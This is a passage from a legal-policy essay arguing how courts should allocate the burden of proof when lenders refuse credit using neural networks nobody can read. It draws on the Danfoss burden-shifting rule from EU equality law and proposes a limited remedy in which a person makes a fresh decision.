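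Doubt about anything the lender has a duty to explain should count against the lender. The lender chose the network, profits from it and decides which records to keep, and it could have used a network that people can read. If neither an extracted program nor reruns of the network can establish a true reason, the lender has not met its duty to give one, and the applicant shouldn't have to prove what the reason was.

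A claim of discrimination is different, because an applicant could allege that any network nobody can read is guessing ethnic origin. If the allegation alone were enough, lenders would lose cases even when they had not discriminated. Under EU equality law, the applicant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice applied this idea to a pay system that employees could not understand. Once a woman showed that women's average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

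The same approach would suit networks. If a lender refuses half of minority applicants and 18% of everyone else, it should have to justify the difference, and it could not defend itself by saying that it can't tell what the network does. An applicant who can't point to a disparity or any other warning sign would still have the burden of proof, but the court should be more lenient with the applicant if the lender has withheld data that could reveal such a sign.

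Someone who offers a program as evidence should have to show that it is reliable. This applies to applicants too, but the court shouldn't hold it against them if they couldn't run a test because the lender refused access.

Lenders may object that these rules would push them towards cruder models that make worse decisions. This is a real drawback, but a limited one, because a lender can often establish which facts mattered by rerunning the model instead of extracting a program. The remedy can also be limited. If nobody can explain a refusal, the court could order the lender to have a person make a new decision on grounds the lender can state. It need not order the loan, because a failed extraction is no evidence that the applicant can repay it.
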